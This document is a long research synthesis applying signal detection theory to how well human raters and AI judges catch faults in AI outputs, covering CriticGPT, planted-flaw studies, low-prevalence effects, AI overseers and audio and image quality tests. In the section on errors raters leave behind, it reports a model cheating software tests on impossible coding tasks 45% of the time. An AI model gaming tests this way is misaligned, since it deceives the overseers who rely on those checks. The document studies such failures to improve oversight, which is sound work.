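An AI judge again agreed with individual experts more than they agreed with each other, with a τ of 0.47 on preference rankings. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact because the judge scored the best models higher than people did and the worst models lower. But τ depends only on the order of the answers, so more extreme scores could not have raised it. It is more likely that the judge ordered answers more consistently, though not necessarily correctly.

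### Agreement on a reference answer

Raters agree more when they all compare a response with the same reference answer. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 people from fields including software, healthcare and law. Each rated ten AI systems on 62 questions, for 29,140 ratings in all. They scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully each response matched a reference answer that experts had written and checked. Before starting, every rater had to reach at least 80% agreement with expert ratings on practice items. The reliability of a single rating, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.84.

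That figure shows that training and a fixed reference can give raters a common standard, but not that the raters could tell good answers from bad ones, because a correct answer that differed from the reference could still get a low rating. The raters had also collected the responses themselves from each system's website, so some may have recognised the source despite the later blinding.

Eight of the ten systems were statistically indistinguishable. Their average ratings were between 1.8 and 1.9, close to the bottom of the scale, which left raters little room to record differences between them. The other two, Claude and Gemini, averaged about 3. The eight may have been about equally far from the reference answers while differing in ways the scale did not measure.

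### When practice helps greatly

Some kinds of experience greatly lower the threshold. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people whether articles were human-written or AI-generated. Each batch contained 30 articles of each kind, matched by topic and length. The table shows the results for a batch whose AI-generated articles were written by GPT-4o, with d′ calculated from the group averages.

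| Raters | AI articles identified | Human articles called AI | Approximate d′ | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not use AI for writing | 56.7% | 52% | 0.1 | 4.03 |
| Five who often used AI for writing | 92.7% | 3% | 3.3 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced raters performed close to chance but felt nearly as confident as the experienced raters. The experienced raters received no training or feedback during the study, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles across five batches.

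This result looks like perceptual learning, in which experience improves discrimination, but the study did not follow anyone as they learned. Russell and colleagues found one excellent rater in a pilot and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so people who already notice differences in prose may simply be more likely to do such work.

The experienced raters used different clues, such as overused words, formulaic sentences or quotations that all sounded alike, so their majority vote could be right even when one of them did badly. One rater identified at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 16.7% of those by a newer model, o1-Pro. This rater took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. When the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid known signs of AI writing, the same rater identified none of its articles, but the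 majority vote was still right about all 60 articles in that batch.

A regular user sees the same stylistic habit thousands of times, within and across articles, but the fault in a medical answer may be a missing warning that matters for one patient. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the variation in errors depended on the particular question. Practice should therefore help raters most with faults that recur in a recognisable form, until a new model changes that form.

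### Checking against known answers

A developer does not need experts to agree when the right answer is known. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated medical cases step by step. According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. On emergency cases the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals would normally give the hardest cases to specialists or teams.

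Physicians' opinions are a poor test of such a system. If the system and the physicians with references made errors independently, the system would be right in about 90% of the cases where exactly one of them was right. A reviewer who rejected every diagnosis that differed from their own would then mostly reject correct ones. But this study, too, tested whether physicians could produce a diagnosis themselves. Some who missed a diagnosis might have recognised it after seeing the system's evidence.

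Cases with known diagnoses still cover only part of medical care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show how patients would fare, and Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients. Outcomes can reveal harm that raters missed and rubrics did not anticipate, but detecting small differences requires large trials. If one system seriously harmed 1% of patients and another 0.5%, a trial would need about 6,200 patients per system to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

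## Code review: hidden errors and AI help for raters

One wrong line in a program can let strangers read private files, and even an experienced reviewer may miss it, so developers have tried giving raters AI help. If raters then report more faults, their sensitivity may have risen, or they may only have lowered their criterion for reporting a fault, which also produces more false alarms.

### Planted flaws in summaries

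In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of short summaries. The models are now obsolete, but later work built on the method. Raters read a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and listed every fault they could find. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. The researchers also asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each, so that some faults were known in advance.

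Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with AI critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the objections that raters made alone to be valid, and 71% of those made with critiques. This small difference suggests that the critiques raised sensitivity. If raters had merely lowered their criterion, they would have made more weak objections, and the valid share should have dropped more.

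The number of mistaken objections per summary still rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39, because raters with help made more objections, both valid and mistaken. The experiment also cannot yield a d′, because every misleading summary contained a flaw and there were no sound ones on which to count false alarms.

AI help raised the share of the model's own summaries that raters criticised from 54% to 78% and cut the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had planted flaws in these summaries, so the change could have come from raters judging more harshly. Saunders and colleagues first tried having raters compare answers, as in preference training, but found that task harder to work with.

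### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews programs. CriticGPT is also outdated now, but the experiment remains one of the most careful tests of AI help for raters.

A rater inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. In one example, a function should have created several separate lists, but the altered version returned the same list several times, so a change to one would change them all. The rater also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Other people and models then reviewed the altered program.

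Because each bug came with a description, raters only had to decide whether a review mentioned it. They agreed with each other more often on that question than on whether a review was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

The human reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers writing shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. Many of the misses may therefore reflect limited effort or knowledge rather than a limit on what people can perceive.

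The choice of bugs put the AI critics at a disadvantage, because an AI critic was supposed to have missed each bug at least once. But CriticGPT had trained on the same kind of bugs, which helped it. It also learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, so it looked better on planted bugs than on naturally occurring ones.

CriticGPT reported more invented problems and trivial complaints than people did, but fewer than ChatGPT. In another test, human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and often deleted some, but they seldom added any, though they were free to keep, edit or delete what they were given. These teams covered serious problems about as thoroughly as CriticGPT alone and more thoroughly than people alone. They raised false alarms less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people alone.

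The teams had both more hits and more false alarms than people alone, which a lower criterion could explain. The comparison with CriticGPT is more informative. The researchers could lengthen or shorten CriticGPT's reviews by changing how much its search procedure rewarded each additional complaint, which worked much like changing its criterion. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more false reports. The teams did better than CriticGPT at any of these settings, so people were adding some real discrimination by deleting bad comments.

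CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem in such an answer, 24% of the second raters who read its critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted an objection that they would have rejected after checking it.

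McAleese and colleagues ran a forced-choice test, which avoids most of these difficulties and is the part of their study closest to preference-based training. They gave raters two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed its tests. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. A stronger critic might have helped, since the researchers used an early one that wrote a single critique, whereas they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find a correct solution.

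### Code reviewers since CriticGPT

CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation, but its successors can search a whole project and run the program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when given these abilities. Changing only its criterion for flagging a problem would have improved one and worsened the other, so this was a gain in sensitivity. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change within it.

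OpenAI deliberately gave this reviewer a strict criterion, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. In its formula, a comment is worth making if

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

where P is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the saving if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should therefore comment only if P is above (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose that fixing a bug early saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then speak up if it is more than 21% sure. If the fault is a typing error that would cost two minutes, the threshold exceeds 100% and the reviewer should stay silent.

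Developers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These rates suggest that many comments were useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. To estimate this, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on problems that people had already confirmed. Even with little compute, it found a large share of the severe ones. But such a test cannot include bugs that nobody has noticed, so it provides little evidence about the errors that matter most here.

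### People miss more when faults are rare

Every program in the planted-bug test contained a bug, whereas most of the code that a strong model writes may contain no serious one. Research on visual search suggests that people are worse at finding faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target of a search was present. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

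The usual explanation is that people shift their criterion. Someone who rarely finds a target comes to expect none and demands more evidence before reporting one. If sensitivity stayed the same, the rise from 7% to 30% corresponds to a criterion shift of about 0.95 standard deviations of the observer's noise.

Such a shift is reasonable for someone who only wants to minimise mistakes. If half of the items contain a target, the criterion that minimises mistakes for an observer with a d′ of 2 misses 16% of targets. If only 1% contain one, the best criterion misses 90%, because a looser one would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses. But this treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% again misses only 16%.

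Other explanations would call for different remedies. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people disengage from the task when there is little to find. In that case, shorter sessions might help more than reminders of how serious a miss is. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that observers sometimes get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly.

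*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people's responses and having them work in pairs. The only one that increased detection of rare targets gave people short bursts in which targets were common and told them whether their answers were correct. It also increased false alarms, as expected if it worked by lowering their criterion for reporting a target.

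Suppose that 100 of 10,000 code changes contain a serious bug, and that a reviewer catches 84% of the bugs and wrongly flags 16% of sound changes. The reviewer finds 84 bugs and raises 1,584 false alarms, so 95% of the flags are wrong. A reviewer who gets this feedback will probably become more reluctant to flag changes. A better model can make the problem worse, because bugs become rarer and reviewers may become more likely to miss those that remain.

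Most of these experiments used images that people searched in seconds, while reviewing code takes minutes and involves reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The experiments still suggest that tests in which every item is faulty will overestimate how many faults people catch in ordinary work. A developer can counter this by mixing in a few items with known faults, a technique researchers also use to test AI judges. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such items did not improve detection over having two people examine each image.

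### Evidence and verdicts

If people overlook faults, a developer might let an AI checker handle most items and send people only those it is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models and asked raters whether each was accurate. An AI checker also researched each sentence online 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that reached the same verdict.

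The checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were correct 71.3% of the time and the checker only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdict for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

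Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the checker's output. Compared with unaided raters, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts did much better when the checker was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, a problem known as over-reliance. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the checker was right and no worse when it was wrong.

Two studies in 2026 covered more kinds of task and found less benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing by confidence on knowledge questions, long documents and tests of deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% with the AI alone to 69.3% with routing. They also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI had low confidence. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because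 they adopted correct answers from the AI. They did not improve significantly on questions that the AI got wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as recognising deception and unsafe plans. They tried two kinds of help. One showed raters up to three possible answers from the Sonnet model in random order. The other had Gemini break the task into parts and fill in the parts where its confidence was high.

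The table shows how often raters were right when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong. The last column gives d′, which measures how well raters could tell when the AI had made a mistake, with disagreement counted as a hit when the AI was wrong and a false alarm when it was right. For the tasks from Shi and colleagues, d′ is only a rough guide because many had more than two possible answers.

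| Study and form of help | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain: no help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 |
| Jain: search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 |
| Shi: no help, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 0.38 |
| Shi: possible answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 0.16 |
| Shi: no help, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| Shi: task divided by Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 0.45 |

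The quotations in the Google DeepMind experiment raised sensitivity, or in Xing's terms, the attention that multiplies a true difference. The help in the newer study mainly made raters agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The same thing happened with detailed plans for AI agents. Raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% after seeing possible answers and 84.9% with the divided task. With help, they also recognised more of the safe plans, so they had apparently become more reluctant to call any plan unsafe.

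Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the changes. On 12.7% of all items, raters working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But none of the routing methods found those items reliably. Even with the best-performing rule for each of 260 set-ups, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

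The benefit of some kinds of help can also fade. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practiced raters, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the checker's verdicts and confidence made raters worse. Their best result was 91.3% accuracy, when raters with access to quotations judged the uncertain sentences. But they compared this with unaided judgments from an earlier round, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

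### A separate second opinion

People cannot over-rely on an AI's answer if they don't see it before judging. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, also without advice, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 existing judgments on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos.

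The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled data. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It also beat advice that came with an explanation, with exceptions only in a test of fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right just 51.1% of the time and the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

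Independence helped mainly because tiebreakers sided with the AI more often than people who received its advice did. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was right, tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time and advised people 34%. When it disagreed and was wrong, the rates were 53% and 20%. If siding with the AI counts as a hit when it was right and a false alarm when it was wrong, d′ is 0.48 for tiebreakers and 0.43 for advised people. The two groups were about equally good at telling when the AI was right, but tiebreakers in effect had a lower criterion for accepting its answer.

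That was an advantage because the AI was right in most disagreements. At these rates, advice would be more accurate if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of disagreements. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than advice. It is therefore a good way to raise average accuracy, but it does poorly at catching the rare serious mistakes of an AI that is usually right.

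### AI overseers can become too suspicious

Developers increasingly have one model check another's work, which raises the same question about criterion and sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers but no people, so the results do not show how human reviewers would behave.

Each overseer read a restaurant request, a set of customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. Half of the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and a customer review always revealed the problem. The researchers also varied the assistant's account of the steps it had taken. Some accounts were short, while in others the assistant went through each requirement in turn and claimed to have checked it.

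Overseers became more suspicious when they were given a detailed account. The share of bad recommendations they caught rose from 99% without an account to 100% with a detailed one, but the share of good recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%, so accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Their d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.66, while their criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.59, where a lower value means a greater readiness to reject. It is hard to estimate d′ precisely when hit rates are nearly perfect, but the rise in false alarms is clear.

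Many of the wrong rejections occurred because the overseers could not tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two thirds. Even then, detailed accounts made some overseers more suspicious. Wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96% for one Qwen model, but by only 8 and 11 percentage points for two Claude Opus models.

The fall in accuracy came from the overseers' criterion, so a developer might reverse it by adjusting how readily they reject, without using stronger models. The experiment does not show whether a detailed account can hide an error, because the evidence of every error was plainly visible.

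### Errors that raters leave behind

The faults discussed so far have been independent of the reviewer's weaknesses. Training a model on raters' choices removes that independence, because it does not discourage the errors raters miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which concerns AI agents that research how to make future AI safe. They argue that if people approve the agents' work during training, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that people are least likely to catch.

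This can happen even if the model never tries to deceive anyone. Suppose that 1,000 answers contain 100 obvious errors and 20 hidden ones, and that raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones. If training then eliminates the errors they caught, 10 obvious errors and 18 hidden ones remain. The total falls from 120 to 28, but the share of errors that raters would catch also falls, from 77% to 39%. A developer who still assumed a 77% detection rate would overestimate it by a factor of about two.

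Hidden errors do not become more common in this example, but they can if a wrong answer looks better than a right one, because training then rewards the error. Researchers have also found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect that people will miss an AI's errors. The AI may make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents with the same training may also repeat the same mistake, so that ten studies that seem to agree provide little more evidence than one. In most fields, later experiments would expose such mistakes, but in safety research the correction might come only after a developer had released a dangerous system.

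This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. It is most convincing when raters miss the same errors and no other check exists. If raters miss different errors, pooling their judgments penalizes the model for more of them.

### Critique, debate and automatic checks

An AI critic can reduce the number of hidden errors by pointing them out before raters choose. The planted-flaw experiments show that this can work, and CriticGPT found faults in answers that a rater had already approved. But a critic may miss the same errors as the model it reviews. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. When given less computing time, the reviewer lost accuracy faster on code the model had written than on human code. A critic may also fail to explain what it has detected. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognise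 some flawed answers but could not describe the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap.

In debate, two models defend opposite answers, and each has an incentive to expose the weakest step in the other's case. The rater may then need to judge only that step instead of the whole answer. McAleese and colleagues cite encouraging results on questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Jain and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not.

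In their own experiment, Jain and colleagues showed raters one AI write-up arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance, but raters did no better than they had without help, perhaps because they ignored both write-ups. The models could not reply to each other, so the experiment was a weak test of debate. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that some of the smaller questions in a debate will still need human judgment, and that existing methods do not show how to combine many uncertain answers that may all be wrong for the same reason.

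Some checks, such as software tests, need no rater. A program passes or fails a test however convincing it looks. But tests cover only what their writers thought of, and models can learn to cheat them. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time.

Critics and automatic checks can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. CriticGPT reviewed a program that should have opened only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked only that a file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir-old". A rater could easily miss this, and so could a test that used ordinary folder names. But a reviewer that can run code could create "/safedir-old" and show that the program opens a file in it. The rater would then only have to recognise the failure, which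 takes far less sensitivity than finding the faulty line.

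## How rater sensitivity could be measured

Nobody has measured a discrimination threshold for AI-written text. Experiments on critiques, flattery and expert grading yield rough values of d′, but they were designed to answer other questions. Engineers who compress sound and images directly measure how well people detect small differences. Their best systems change the original so little that most people notice nothing, so the engineers had to design tests that work at the limit of perception.

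### Listening for small flaws

In 1994, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, first approved its procedure for assessing small impairments in audio. In the current edition, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), a listener switches freely among three versions of a 10- to 25-second excerpt. Version A is the original. One of B and C is the original again and the other is a processed copy, but the listener isn't told which is which. The listener grades both against A, from 1.0 ("very annoying") to 5.0 ("imperceptible"), and must give exactly one of them a 5.0.

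By making listeners guess, that last rule gets around their criterion, which is how sure they must be before they report a flaw. The ITU explains that some people can hear very small flaws but are too cautious to say so, and would otherwise give both versions a 5.0.

Under the ITU's rules for listening tests, a finding that a panel heard no difference counts only if the experimenters show that the test could have revealed one. They may need to add anchors, which are flaws that earlier research has shown experts can detect and other people cannot. If any listener misses the anchors, the experimenters must replace that listener and run the test again. Votes on AI models rarely include such a check. HUMAINE's participants called a tie in 65% of their verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, but without anchors it is unclear whether they would have noticed an unsafe answer.

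However, an anchor has to resemble the fault in question. The raters in Microsoft's translation test saw one sentence at a time, so even if they caught every planted mistranslation, they couldn't have noticed a name that changed between sentences.

The ITU lets experimenters discard listeners who cannot tell the hidden original from the copy, but never those whose grades merely differ from the average. This is also a good rule for people who rate AI outputs, because screening them by agreement with each other could remove the one person who noticed a fault that everyone else missed. The ITU also recommends leaving easy items out of the screening, because they make poor listeners look competent.

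The listeners are experts, and they train for up to three hours on the same material they will later grade, discussing its flaws in small groups. Grading sessions last no more than 20 to 30 minutes, with rests at least as long between them. Under these conditions, 20 listeners are often enough. The test aims to find problems that the general public might notice only after long use, and ITU does not present the listeners' judgments as the public's. Some people may have noticed GPT-4o's flattery in this way, after long use.

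### Magnifying the difference

Image researchers also make the flaws easier to see. JPEG, the committee behind the image format, began work on a method for doing this in 2021, and it became an international standard in February 2026. Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, showed observers two compressed versions of a picture and asked which was more distorted, with "not sure" as a third option. The researchers enlarged the pictures, doubled every difference from the original, and made the flaws flicker by switching between each picture and the original ten times a second. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) had tested these three aids separately and in every combination.

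Scores obtained this way describe the magnified pictures, so the researchers also collected a smaller set of judgments on untouched pictures and fitted curves to convert one scale into the other. Across about 440,000 responses, the aids roughly doubled the perceived differences. By Lee's rule, detecting a difference of a quarter of a just-noticeable difference (JND) takes about 590 votes, but only about 150 if magnification doubles the difference.

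For text, a developer could highlight the sentences where two answers contradict each other, or add an AI critique. Raters would judge every pair with the aid and a sample of pairs without it, so that the same conversion could be used. One conversion is unlikely to fit every kind of fault. Even for images, the best fit used a separate curve for each of 25 combinations of picture and compression method. Highlighting might make a wrong dose much easier to notice but not help with a missing warning, because there would be no sentence to highlight.

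Testolina and colleagues recruited observers online and included trap questions that paired the original picture with its most distorted version. They discarded every batch with less than 70% correct answers on these pairs, which removed 47% of the magnified batches. They also showed pairs of identical pictures. Observers at first tended to answer "right" on these, but the bias disappeared once the unreliable batches were removed, so it had come from people who were not really doing the task.

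Fine differences are also hard to measure automatically. *JPEG AIC2026* (Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues, 2026) presents 9,618 compressed images, produced in steps of about 0.2 just noticeable differences (JND) and scored with 36 quality measures. The measures disagreed more as the steps became smaller. An automatic measure also set the step size, so the dataset still needs human judgments. Developers face the same problem when they test an AI judge by its agreement with people, because high agreement on easy pairs does not show that the judge can distinguish close ones.

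### Telling two things apart and preferring one

The JPEG standard *Subjective quality assessment of high-fidelity images* (ISO/IEC, 2026) distinguishes fidelity, which is faithfulness to the original image, from appeal, which is how pleasing a picture looks regardless of the original. Sharpening a photograph, for example, can increase its appeal but reduce its fidelity. The standard covers the measurement of fidelity only. A preference vote on two AI answers can mix fidelity with appeal, since a reader may prefer the answer that misreports its source.

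Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, measured discrimination and preference separately. They studied four systems that remove noise from speech, using 45 four-second recordings and 92 volunteers. In one block of trials, volunteers took a triangle test. They heard three clips, two identical and one from a different source, and picked the odd one out, guessing if necessary. In another block, they heard two clips and chose which they would prefer for everyday listening, or answered "no preference".

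Listeners found the odd clip 70% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. A triangle test is difficult, so this score understates their sensitivity. In the standard signal detection model, 70% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5, which would give 96% correct in a forced choice between two clips if the listener knew what to listen for. This conversion is rough because the 70% is an average over easy and hard recordings. Yet listeners stated a preference in only 68% of trials, and those preferences often conflicted. For example, they could distinguish one system's output from clean speech but on average liked the two equally.

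A tied vote can therefore hide a difference that people easily perceive. Automatic measures did not reliably detect these differences either. PESQ, a widely used measure of speech quality, correlated at only 0.05 with how well listeners told clips apart, although the best measure reached 0.62.

### Planting faults of known severity

For text, experimenters could take answers that experts have checked and add one fault to a copy of each. In a medical answer, the fault might be a dose that is wrong by 10%, by half or by a factor of ten. Raters would then compare each original with its faulty copy, and the experimenters would know which choice was correct.

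*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested AI judges with planted errors. The test started from 193 correct runs, most of them produced by an AI agent working in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal point.

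When the judges saw only the agent's final answer and not the full record, they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs. The table shows their results with the full record. Ghafouri's measure compares how often a judge flags a faulty run with how often it flags the correct run from which the faulty one was made. The values in the last two columns come from applying the standard formulas to the published rates.

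| AI judge | Errors caught | False alarms | Ghafouri's measure | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 | 2.9 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 | 2.9 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 | 2.9 | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | 2.8 | −0.34 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 | 2.3 | 0.00 |

The first four judges were about equally sensitive and differed mainly in how readily they flagged a run. gpt-oss 120B did better than the smaller gpt-oss model on Ghafouri's measure, but its d′ was no higher, though d′ is imprecise here because false-alarm rates were near 1%. A study of human raters should report both sensitivity and readiness to flag, so that a difference in one isn't mistaken for a difference in the other.

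The results also show that the harm a fault could cause and the difficulty of spotting it need separate scales. Ghafouri graded potential harm by rule, without review by clinicians. The judges caught 93% of tenfold dose errors but only 49% of misreported clinical values, although some of the misreported values could have led to harm. A pilot group of raters would have to measure how hard each planted fault is to spot.

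A rater can notice a fault without reporting it in the verdict. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had passed a run with a misreported value, and in nine of them the judge had acknowledged the contradiction in the explanation. Human raters should therefore mark what they noticed as well as give a verdict.

### Pairs with nothing to find

Some pairs should contain no difference. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges two copies of the same answer and counted how often they picked a winner. The term "dark current" comes from light sensors, which produce a small current even in darkness.

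In their main study, Usami and colleagues had two judges compare identical answers to 102 tasks under each of two prompts. The judges never picked a winner, so with 102 trials the true rate of picking a winner is probably below 2.9%. A judge that always called a tie would also pass this test, so the researchers checked whether the same judges could recognise a better answer. The judges chose it 82% and 87% of the time under a neutral prompt, but only 59% and 79% under a strict one.

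A smaller experiment used a series of answers, each meeting one more requirement than the last. With the neutral prompt, one model picked a winner in 26% of comparisons between answers that met the same requirements in different words, and it chose the better answer in 94% of comparisons between answers one requirement apart. The strict prompt cut the false preferences to zero but also cut correct choices to 50%, and the missed cases became ties. The strict prompt apparently led the model to apply a stricter criterion for naming a winner, although the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of sensitivity.

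Another model always picked a winner between differently worded answers that met the same requirements. In 58 of 60 such pairs, it chose the answer in the same position after the order was reversed. It had called a tie on every pair of identical, non-blank answers, so a test with only identical pairs would have missed the problem.

Pairs of identical texts would be an even weaker test for people, who can see at a glance that the texts match. Human raters should also get pairs with harmless differences, such as a reordered list or a synonym. Usami and colleagues warn that the answers in such pairs may not be exactly equal in quality, so experts would have to approve each pair first.

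### From choices to a curve

For each pair, the rater would first choose the answer with fewer or less serious faults, with no option to call a tie. The rater would then say whether the answers differ in any way that matters. The choice comes first because someone who has just reported no difference may not bother to choose carefully.

Raters can be asked which answer in a pair is better and whether they noticed a difference. Their choice of the better answer measures discrimination with little influence from their criterion, which is how readily they report a difference. Their reports of a difference give a hit rate on pairs where one answer has a fault and a false-alarm rate on pairs where neither does, and the criterion can be calculated from these two rates. Suppose a rater reports no difference on 100 faulty pairs but picks the sound answer in 65 of them, when guessing would average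 50. That rater has useful information that would have been lost if they had marked those pairs as ties.

A third question could ask raters which answer they would rather receive. This would separate their sensitivity to differences between answers from the standard they use to choose one. Raters might identify a flattering answer as less accurate and still want it. A separate group might answer this question, since asking people to look for faults could change what they prefer.

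An experimenter can find a threshold efficiently by adjusting the difficulty as the rater works, a method called an adaptive staircase. The first pair contains an obvious fault. After each correct choice, the next fault is one step harder to see, and after each wrong choice, it is three steps easier. The difficulty settles where the rater is right 75% of the time, because the rater then makes three correct choices for each wrong one and the steps cancel out.

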